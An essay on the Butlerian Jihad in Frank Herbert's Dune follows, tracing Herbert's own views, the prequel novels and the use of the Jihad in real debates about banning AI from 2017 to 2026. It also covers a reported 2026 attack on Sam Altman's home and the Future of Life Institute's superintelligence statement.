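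Herbert's cheerful computer manual contradicts the machine-revolt reading of the Jihad, if that reading is taken as his prediction, but it fits the domination reading quite well. In the speech, Herbert complained that people had to depend on programmers, who could only guess at what their customers wanted. He wanted everyone to learn enough to make the machine do what they wanted themselves. Taking computers away from everybody, as the Jihad did, and giving them to everybody, as Herbert and Barnard wanted, are both responses to a few people controlling the machines. There is no sign that Herbert preferred the fictional remedy to his own.

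His other remarks from the period are consistent with this. In a 1981 interview with Pat Stone for *Mother Earth News*, Herbert complained that most science fiction writers had "the technological toy syndrome", a belief that technology alone could solve problems. But he was just as impatient with environmentalists who thought that removing one pollutant would solve everything, and he said he most distrusted would-be improvers with "only one course of action in mind". John Elkington, who profiled him the same year, reports that Herbert thought the century had "a tiger by the tail in technology" and wanted to humanise technology rather than dismiss it.

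### Ix and the hunting machines

Herbert had the manuscript of *God Emperor of Dune* (1981) with him when he talked to McNelly, and its main character, Leto II, says nearly the same things. The novel is set some 3,500 years after the first three. Leto has turned himself into a half-human, half-sandworm creature and rules as a tyrant. He says that "the target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines," and that people had set machines to usurp their sense of beauty and the "selfdom" from which they make living judgments. His warning that machines increase the number of things people can do without thinking is one of Herbert's clearest statements of the dependence reading.

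Here, unusually, a character agrees with his author closely enough that readers can fairly take Leto as speaking for Herbert. But Leto is an odd champion of independent judgment, because he has spent millennia making everyone else's decisions. He also breaks the Jihad's rules by keeping his journals on a forbidden device that records his thoughts.

Leto buys the device from Ix, one of the two planets that escaped the worst of the Jihad. Herbert told McNelly that the Ixians had managed this because they "emulated the hedgehog", as The Augustry transcribes it. They made themselves too hard to attack for it to be worthwhile, and in return they promised not to bring lots of computers and strange inventions back into everyone else's society. They also made themselves useful, and Herbert thought of Ix as a confederation of planets that supplied parts for the Guild's ships, rather as outside firms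 make brakes and transmissions for General Motors. By the later novels the Ixians have built a machine that can replace the Guild's navigators. So the ban survives as a bargain that powerful people break when it suits them. Herbert didn't dismiss the Ixians' belief that humanity's future is technological. "I'm not saying that it isn't", he told McNelly.

The strongest evidence for the machine-revolt reading also comes from *God Emperor*. Leto gives Siona, a young rebel descended from his own family, a vision of the future his rule is meant to prevent. She sees "seeking machines" closing in, smells blood and entrails, and finds "cowering humans in their burrows" with no escape. Even *Dune notes*, which otherwise rejects the idea of a robot uprising, accepts that the vision shows extinction by machine. *Dune notes* connects these machines to Ixian attempts to build self-guiding, adaptive hunter-seekers,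 the flying assassination needles of the first novel.

Herbert evidently thought that machines could wipe out the human race. But Siona sees a possible future, not the Jihad. If the link to Ix is right, the machines she sees began as weapons that people chose to build, much like the automatic war machines Herbert had described to McNelly. They could have escaped their makers' control without wanting to rule anyone.

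In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), the last novel Herbert finished in the series, a Bene Gesserit leader named Odrade realises she has touched on the force behind the Jihad, "mob motivation". *Dune notes* argues that people fighting for survival don't need a mob's motives, but people can form a mob against a real danger. Still, the phrase fits Herbert's talk of Iran and of hanging an innocent man, and it is much less flattering than the account of the revolt that Odrade's predecessor gives Paul in *Dune* (1965).

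### McNelly's encyclopedia and the prequel that never appeared

McNelly raised the possibility of a novel about the Jihad during the 1980 conversations, and Herbert replied that there could undoubtedly be many. Herbert had no planet of origin in mind for the war and told McNelly, "You can create that."

McNelly's contributors gave the Jihad an origin story in *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), which is written as a work of scholarship from the distant future of the series. In their account, the Jihad is named after Jehanne Butler, whose daughter is aborted by a hospital on medical grounds that turn out to be false. She discovers that the hospital's director, a self-programming computer, has been ordering unjustified abortions, and the revolt grows from there. The story best suits the dependence reading, because the machine does serious harm in a job that people gave it.

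Herbert wrote a foreword giving the book his "delighted approval", while reserving his own view on matters he might still want to explore. In a statement that *Dune notes* reproduces, McNelly says the two men then planned to write a prequel about the Jihad together, broadly following the encyclopedia's story. He says Herbert agreed to his general outline and first chapter but died before they could go on. They had mostly discussed it by phone, and McNelly had no written notes from Herbert, so the account depends on McNelly's word, though the plan follows naturally from the tapes. If McNelly was right, Herbert was content for the Jihad to begin with a hospital administrator rather than a robot army.

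### Legends of Dune

Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, a science fiction writer, wrote the prequels that did appear, and they set the encyclopedia aside. In a letter that McNelly also signed, they described it as an alternate *Dune* universe that did not necessarily represent Frank Herbert's canon. They told the story of the war in the *Legends of Dune* trilogy: *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *The Machine Crusade* (2003) and *The Battle of Corrin* (2004).

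In their version, humanity has grown lazy under an old empire whose machines do most of the work. Twenty ambitious people, who call themselves the Titans and take names from myth and history, reprogram the machines and use them to conquer the empire. They later move their brains into mechanical bodies to go on ruling. One of them, Xerxes, is too lazy to govern and delegates more and more of the work to an artificial intelligence. Another had already given the machines a desire to conquer. The intelligence takes over, calls itself Omnius, makes the Titans its servants and enslaves everyone else on its worlds. Centuries later Erasmus, an independent robot who experiments on people to understand them, kills the small son of a captive noblewoman, Serena Butler. The killing sets off the revolt, and she becomes its figurehead.

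Brian Herbert and Anderson drew on the earlier books for their backstory. The lazy empire reflects the dependence reading, and the Titans' conquest closely matches the Reverend Mother's line about men with machines. But the war itself is against Omnius, and people fight it because the alternative is slavery or death. Frank Herbert had said that the crusaders were hanging an innocent man, whereas in *Legends of Dune* the machines are guilty.

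The prequels change the purpose of the commandment. After a war against Omnius, a ban on thinking machines is an ordinary security measure that needs no theory about attitudes or selfdom to justify it. The prequels also turn the battle that gave the imperial house of Corrino its name into the machines' last stand. Frank Herbert had described it as a settlement among human rulers who had decided that the fighting was "bad for business".

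### The dispute over the notes

Brian Herbert and Anderson later finished the original series, which had stopped on a cliffhanger, with *Hunters of Dune* (2006) and *Sandworms of Dune* (2007). At the end of *Chapterhouse: Dune*, an elderly couple called Daniel and Marty watch the heroes escape. In the closing pages of *Hunters*, they turn out to be Omnius and Erasmus, who have survived for some fifteen thousand years. Many readers did not believe Frank Herbert had planned this. *Dune notes* points out that in *Chapterhouse* the couple appear to be highly developed Face Dancers, the artificial shape-changers of the series, and calls the fanatical machine enemy a science fiction cliché.

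Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson reply that they worked from Frank Herbert's own material. In an interview with Amazon, which *Dune notes* quotes, Brian Herbert says that the estate's attorney found two safe-deposit keys years after his father's death, and that the boxes held notes for a seventh novel. Anderson adds that Brian then found cartons marked "Dune Notes" while clearing out his garage, and that they used many of the notes for an earlier set of prequels, the *House* novels. Their website credits Frank Herbert with a scene in one of those novels. They didn't print the outline for the seventh book alongside the two novels they based on it, so readers couldn't compare them.

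Frank Herbert probably left notes for a seventh novel, although some sceptics doubt that there were any and cite his statement that the story of *Dune* was all in his head until he typed it. On the tapes in The Augustry, however, he told McNelly that he had put some of his background thinking on paper and kept some of it in his head, and he mentioned notes for an idea he had dropped from *God Emperor*.

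Whether Omnius was in the notes is a separate question. Frank Herbert could have invented him in the five or six years after the tapes, starting from Siona's vision. But in 1980 he hadn't decided where the Jihad took place or how long it lasted, and he was happy to let McNelly's contributors make that up, so he can't have worked out much of a war with Omnius by then.

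## The Jihad in arguments about stopping AI, 2017 to 2026

Writers who cite the Jihad in arguments about real AI often mix Frank Herbert's version with the prequels'. *Maniacal Visions*, an essay in the Christian magazine Plough, opens with machines that "will try to eat us all" and attributes the vision to *Dune*, though it fits the prequels much better. In Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, overreliance on machines creates a ruling class of technocrats, whom people fear more than the machines. This domination reading is much closer to Herbert's version.

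### Expensive energy and bad rules

John Michael Greer, who writes about the decline of industrial society, thought a real Butlerian Jihad about as likely as "a resumption of the Punic Wars". But in *The Butlerian Future*, posted on a mirror of his blog in 2017 and possibly older, he argues that people could drift into a world like Herbert's without any revolt. He says machines are cheaper than workers only because fossil fuels have been cheap. Machines need pure and precisely controlled inputs, whereas people need food, warmth and company, and can make do with many substitutes. Hero of Alexandria had a steam turbine in antiquity, but it remained a toy because human labour cost less. If fuel becomes scarce, Greer expects trained people to be better value than machines again, and he suggests reviving disciplines such as the medieval art of memory.

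Greer's argument works better for steam engines than for computers. Arithmetic takes so little energy that a pocket calculator can run on a strip of solar cells, using far less than a clerk doing the same sums. His argument is stronger for manufacturing, since making chips takes very specialised materials. He borrows only the aftermath of the Jihad (the Mentats and the schools), and nobody in his future decides to give up computers.

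In *Leto among the Machines* (2018), a post on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with the risks of AI, Virgil Kurkjian accepts that a ban on machines that might exterminate us makes sense, but asks why anyone would ban a calculator. Kurkjian's answer is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a company's program forwards only job applicants with a master's degree, people will collect degrees whether or not the degrees make them better at the job, and the rich and well connected will collect them fastest. A human interviewer can change the questions. The simpler the machine, the cruder the signal it needs, so by this argument simple machines do the most damage. Kurkjian concludes that people should automate less and give important decisions to able individuals.

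The post relies on Leto II's remark about the "machine-attitude", so it extends the dependence reading to office rules. It also describes a war in which strong AI nearly wiped out humanity, which Herbert never wrote. A commenter explained the missing calculators more simply, arguing that any machine that thinks for people leaves them less able to adapt, and that over thousands of years they will eventually have to adapt to something. That seems closer to what Leto says.

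*Nemesis Among the Machines*, a blogger's reply to Kurkjian, blames individuals. The blogger thinks that officials who refuse to help are hiding behind the rules, and that computers make this easier. The blogger proposes making a named person responsible for every decision, with the power to overrule the machine. The blogger's belief that bureaucrats tend to be petty sadists has little support, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The proposal also addresses the Reverend Mother's complaint about "men with machines" without banning anything.

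### Erik Hoel's proposal for a ban

On June 30, 2021, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, in which he called for a ban on strong AI, meaning a system with general intelligence like a person's. In the subtitle, he proposed treating AI research like human-animal hybrids. He did not object to programs built for one task. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, was not yet strong AI but might be getting close.

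Hoel begins by rejecting the usual way of arguing about AI, which is to predict its consequences. One person may forecast extermination by a superintelligence while another forecasts wonderful hospitals, automated farms and endless leisure, and neither can prove the other wrong. Hoel wants an objection that would hold even if the optimists were right about the benefits.

Hoel makes two arguments against strong AI. The first is that developers would probably create a series of damaged minds, or monsters, before they got a working one. The second, which he considers far more important, is that strong AI is immoral in itself. He asks what anybody would do with it except keep it as a slave. He also calls it an abomination because it would be a mind that had not evolved, and he told a reader that it was very unlikely to have a mammal's capacity for love. Most people would refuse to let a laboratory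 breed a human-animal hybrid, whatever medical benefits it promised, and Hoel wants them to react to strong AI in the same way.

In practice, he would put the burden of proof on the developer. A company would have to show that its system was specialised, could not pass certain general tests, and was "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are".

Hoel treats Herbert's commandment as a moral rule to adopt, which makes him more faithful to *Dune* than most. His comparison with hybrids has a parallel in *Dune Messiah*, where the Reverend Mother takes the Jihad to mean that nobody may treat people as breeding stock. But his two complaints about strong AI, that it would be a slave and that it would be an abomination, are hard to reconcile. If the machine would be a slave, it has interests that deserve respect, and calling it an abomination doesn't respect them. Disgust is also an unreliable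 guide, and one of his readers pointed out that people had used similar arguments against embryonic stem cell research.

The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied in *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, named after Ray Bradbury's story about a time traveller who crushes a butterfly and changes history. De Vries agrees that we shouldn't create abominations but thinks Hoel's test is unworkable, because a company can only learn whether a system would pass by building it and running the test. If it passes, the company has already built a possibly conscious machine and must either kill it or keep it. A mind very unlike ours might go unnoticed. De Vries adds that regulators want AI systems to explain their decisions, and that the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai had proposed enabling machines to report on their own internal states for this purpose. That ability may be one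 of the main functions of consciousness, so a rule meant to make AI accountable could push developers towards what Hoel wants to forbid.

De Vries concludes that only a ban on all AI research would be certain to work, but he thinks it would sacrifice too much. He estimates that self-driving cars could save 135,000 lives a year, assuming they prevent a tenth of road deaths. A ban would also prevent countless healthy AIs from existing, and he thinks their good lives could justify some failures along the way.

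The point about testing is the best of these. Hoel asks companies to prove the absence of consciousness, which nobody can measure. The engineer in *Destination: Void* had a similar problem, since he could not check whether he had built a conscious machine. But the point also counts against de Vries, who wants developers to go ahead while minimising the damage. If nobody can detect consciousness, nobody can tell how much damage they are doing. His argument about future AIs is weaker still, because a being that never exists has no grounds for complaint.

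### Jobs, abstinence and a war that never happened

By 2023 ChatGPT was in wide use, and prominent technologists had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI development. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, thought this was far too little. In an essay for the magazine *Compact*, he called for an indefinite ban to protect people's livelihoods. He believed that voters on the left and right had turned against free trade and constant disruption because they wanted security, and that automation would take away whatever they gained from bringing factories home. Since AI threatened office workers first and might reach manual workers later, he hoped for a "class truce" between the two groups.

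Cuenco proposes national codes for every industry, written to be politically hard to loosen. They would restrict a system more tightly the more general, generative and human-like it was. He would allow existing data analytics, specialised AI in laboratories and factories, and military AI for keeping up with rivals. Techdirt's *2023*, a critical review of that year's "AI panic", lists his essay as a call for a literal Butlerian Jihad. That is unfair, because Cuenco asks for a "peaceful, pre-emptive reformation" and says outright that he doesn't mean a violent uprising.

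Cuenco quotes *God Emperor of Dune* and hopes, as Greer does, that people without thinking machines would develop their own talents. Cuenco adds an economic policy to this dependence reading. Herbert would probably have disliked two parts of the policy. It exempts weapons, although automatic war machines helped to set off Herbert's Jihad. Cuenco also trusts "responsible and conscientious elites" to decide how much progress a society should have, which is more or less the kind of trust Herbert warns against in the *Dune* novels.

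Settecase's answer of July 2024 is less demanding, since readers can refuse to use generative AI without waiting for a law. That summer the Chilean novelist Benjamín Labatut opened *The Gods of Logic*, an essay in *Harper's*, by mourning the dead of the Jihad as if it were real, then told readers that it had never happened. Labatut takes the scale and horror of the war from Herbert but does not propose a ban.

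### The case against a Jihad

Readers of James Poulos's 2021 book *Human Forever* kept asking him when the real Jihad would start. In *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, published in The Blaze, he opposes any such thing for Christian reasons. He argues that holy war has a terrible record, in the West as well as in Islam, and that for about five hundred years each big advance in communications has brought another round of slaughter, in which people thought their cause excused any means and invented better weapons. He doubts that people can learn how to respond to technology from a story set in a universe without Christ. He would rather people freely pressed the "off" button, out of love for what God made them, than defined themselves by an enemy.

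Poulos says the most important detail in the story is probably that humanity had to destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to beat the machines. That detail comes from the prequels, but his argument doesn't need it, because Herbert's appendix already has two generations of chaos. The argument is strong against anyone who wants a war, but much weaker against Cuenco, who wants legislation. The "off" button is also a limited answer, because a person who stops using a chatbot does not stop a company from training the next one.

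Liam Mullally objects from the left in *The Prospect of Butlerian Jihad*. Mullally credits today's machine-breakers with drawing attention to exploitation, but thinks people who reject technology wholesale rely on a romantic idea of a pure human nature that machines corrupt. This is a fair criticism of Hoel's talk of abominations, but it hardly applies to the domination reading, which is about who owns the machines and requires no theory of human nature.

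The most common practical objection is that nobody could enforce a ban. De Vries expects North Korea to refuse to sign any treaty and to race ahead, leaving the most powerful AI to the worst governments. Hoel wrote that only a few very large companies could afford to train such systems, so regulators would know where to look. He also cited the 1972 convention banning biological weapons as a success, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it.

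Some campaigners for a ban accept that enforcement will get harder. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train today's language models on specialised commercial hardware. If another discovery made powerful AI trainable on ordinary consumer machines, the measures needed to stop it would be more onerous and fail sooner. The supplement therefore also argues for banning research into better algorithms. This follows from the premise, but it means policing ideas as well as data centres. The supplement concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and in *Dune* even a taboo lasting ten thousand years does not shut down Ix.

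Critics can also point out that Herbert's ban was followed by an emperor, a caste system and a drug monopoly. Cuenco mentions only that human abilities flourished. A defender of the ban might answer that Herbert thought people naturally fall into feudalism, so the empire could have been feudal even with computers, and that a novel's plot is not evidence of what a law would do. Both answers are reasonable, but Herbert's mechanism is still plausible. Once machines can't do the work, whoever trains or employs the remaining experts gains power over everyone else. A ban that exempts the armed forces, as Cuenco's does, would leave governments with the same kind of advantage.

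### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. McBryde (2026) recounts in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* that the suspect had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord. He had also taken part in online forums connected with PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against the development of more powerful AI. Both groups distanced themselves from the attack and stressed that they advocate nonviolence.

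Prosecutors also accuse Moreno-Gama of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. In June, Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that detectives were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. On July 8 a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of prosecution,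 but the defence was not pursuing it at that stage.

Critics had been complaining about apocalyptic language for years. Techdirt objected in 2023 to "end times" scenarios, and Poulos counts talk of airstrikes on data centres among the "jihad-like options" now in circulation. Yudkowsky had raised airstrikes as a way states might enforce a treaty, which is very different from one man with a bottle of petrol, though a frightened person may not distinguish between them. The attacker's screen name shows that he knew the phrase, but not that *Dune* or a warning about extinction caused the attack. The evidence about his mental state also makes any simple account of his motives doubtful.

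### The Pope's encyclical and McBryde's correction

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of his papacy. Users of Instagram and X took it for an anti-AI manifesto and joked that the Pope had declared the Butlerian Jihad. A programming humour site was still posting a version of the joke on October 2, under the title *Pope Declares Butlerian Jihad* (2026). An encyclical is a letter of Catholic teaching. It cannot ban a technology and is not an order to destroy computers. The title *Magnifica Humanitas* means "magnificent humanity", which is closer to the principle in Herbert's appendix, "Man may not be replaced", than to the war.

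McBryde, writing the same month, enjoys the joke but thinks the slogan has become dangerous. He argues that people quote the commandment without its context, as fundamentalists quote the Bible. He reads the Jihad as a story about domination, "a war on technocracy, not technology", and says it never justified vigilante violence. He also notes that the revolt leads to stagnation, and that Herbert's last reference to it concerns "mob motivation".

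McBryde is mostly right about what worried Herbert but wrong about the target, which he says "was never the tools, but the craftsmen". Herbert said nearly the opposite on the 1980 tapes, where the crusaders wrongly blame the computer. McBryde's version is also awkward a month after someone firebombed the home of someone who makes AI, because anger at people is more dangerous than anger at machines.

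The phrase spread further as the third of Denis Villeneuve's *Dune* films approached. Villar (2026), in *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI*, used the release of the film's teaser to discuss real AI. In September the activist Bill Weinberg devoted a podcast to the subject, *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (CounterVortex, 2026). Weinberg welcomes the growing protests against AI but criticises "counter-productive adventurism", and treats Samuel Butler and Herbert as prophets. He also mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for legislation to pause "superintelligent" AI, a far milder measure than the crusade in the podcast's title.

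### The fictional ban and a real proposal

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It demanded "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions were met, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) reports that the statement had more than 30,000 signatories within days, but calls the proposal futile and potentially dangerous.

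| | The ban in *Dune* | The Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Machines "in the likeness of a human mind"; in practice, nearly all computers | Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work |
| Trigger | A revolt by people who had lived with the machines | A warning, before anyone builds one |
| Duration | No end date; about ten thousand years so far | Until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
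| Enforcement | Mobs, then religion and custom, with an exception for Ix | None specified |
| Who decides | The rebels, then the religious leaders who wrote the scripture | Scientists and the public, through no named body |

The difference in trigger matters politically because Herbert's rebels were reacting to machines they knew, while the signatories have to persuade people about something that does not exist yet. On this point Cuenco quotes Enoch Powell's 1968 speech against immigration, identifying Powell only as an English parliamentarian. Powell said that preventable evils "are not demonstrable until they have occurred". This is true of every feared disaster, including those that never come, so it doesn't help anyone decide which warnings to believe.

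The Statement and Herbert's commandment differ in scope. An ordinary chatbot would be legal under the Statement, but the commandment probably forbids it. The Statement covers a system that does science far better than any human being, by methods no human mind could use, but the commandment might not if "likeness" refers to how a machine works inside. People who quote the commandment against superintelligence may therefore be using a rule that doesn't cover it.

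If a company convinced nearly all scientists that its superintelligence was safe and would do exactly what the company told it, that would satisfy the Statement's first condition, which deals with the danger of machines acting on their own. It would also let a few people control an enormously powerful machine, which is what the Reverend Mother warned Paul about. Public support would be the only remaining obstacle, and the signatories did not say how to measure it or whether the public could change its mind afterwards.
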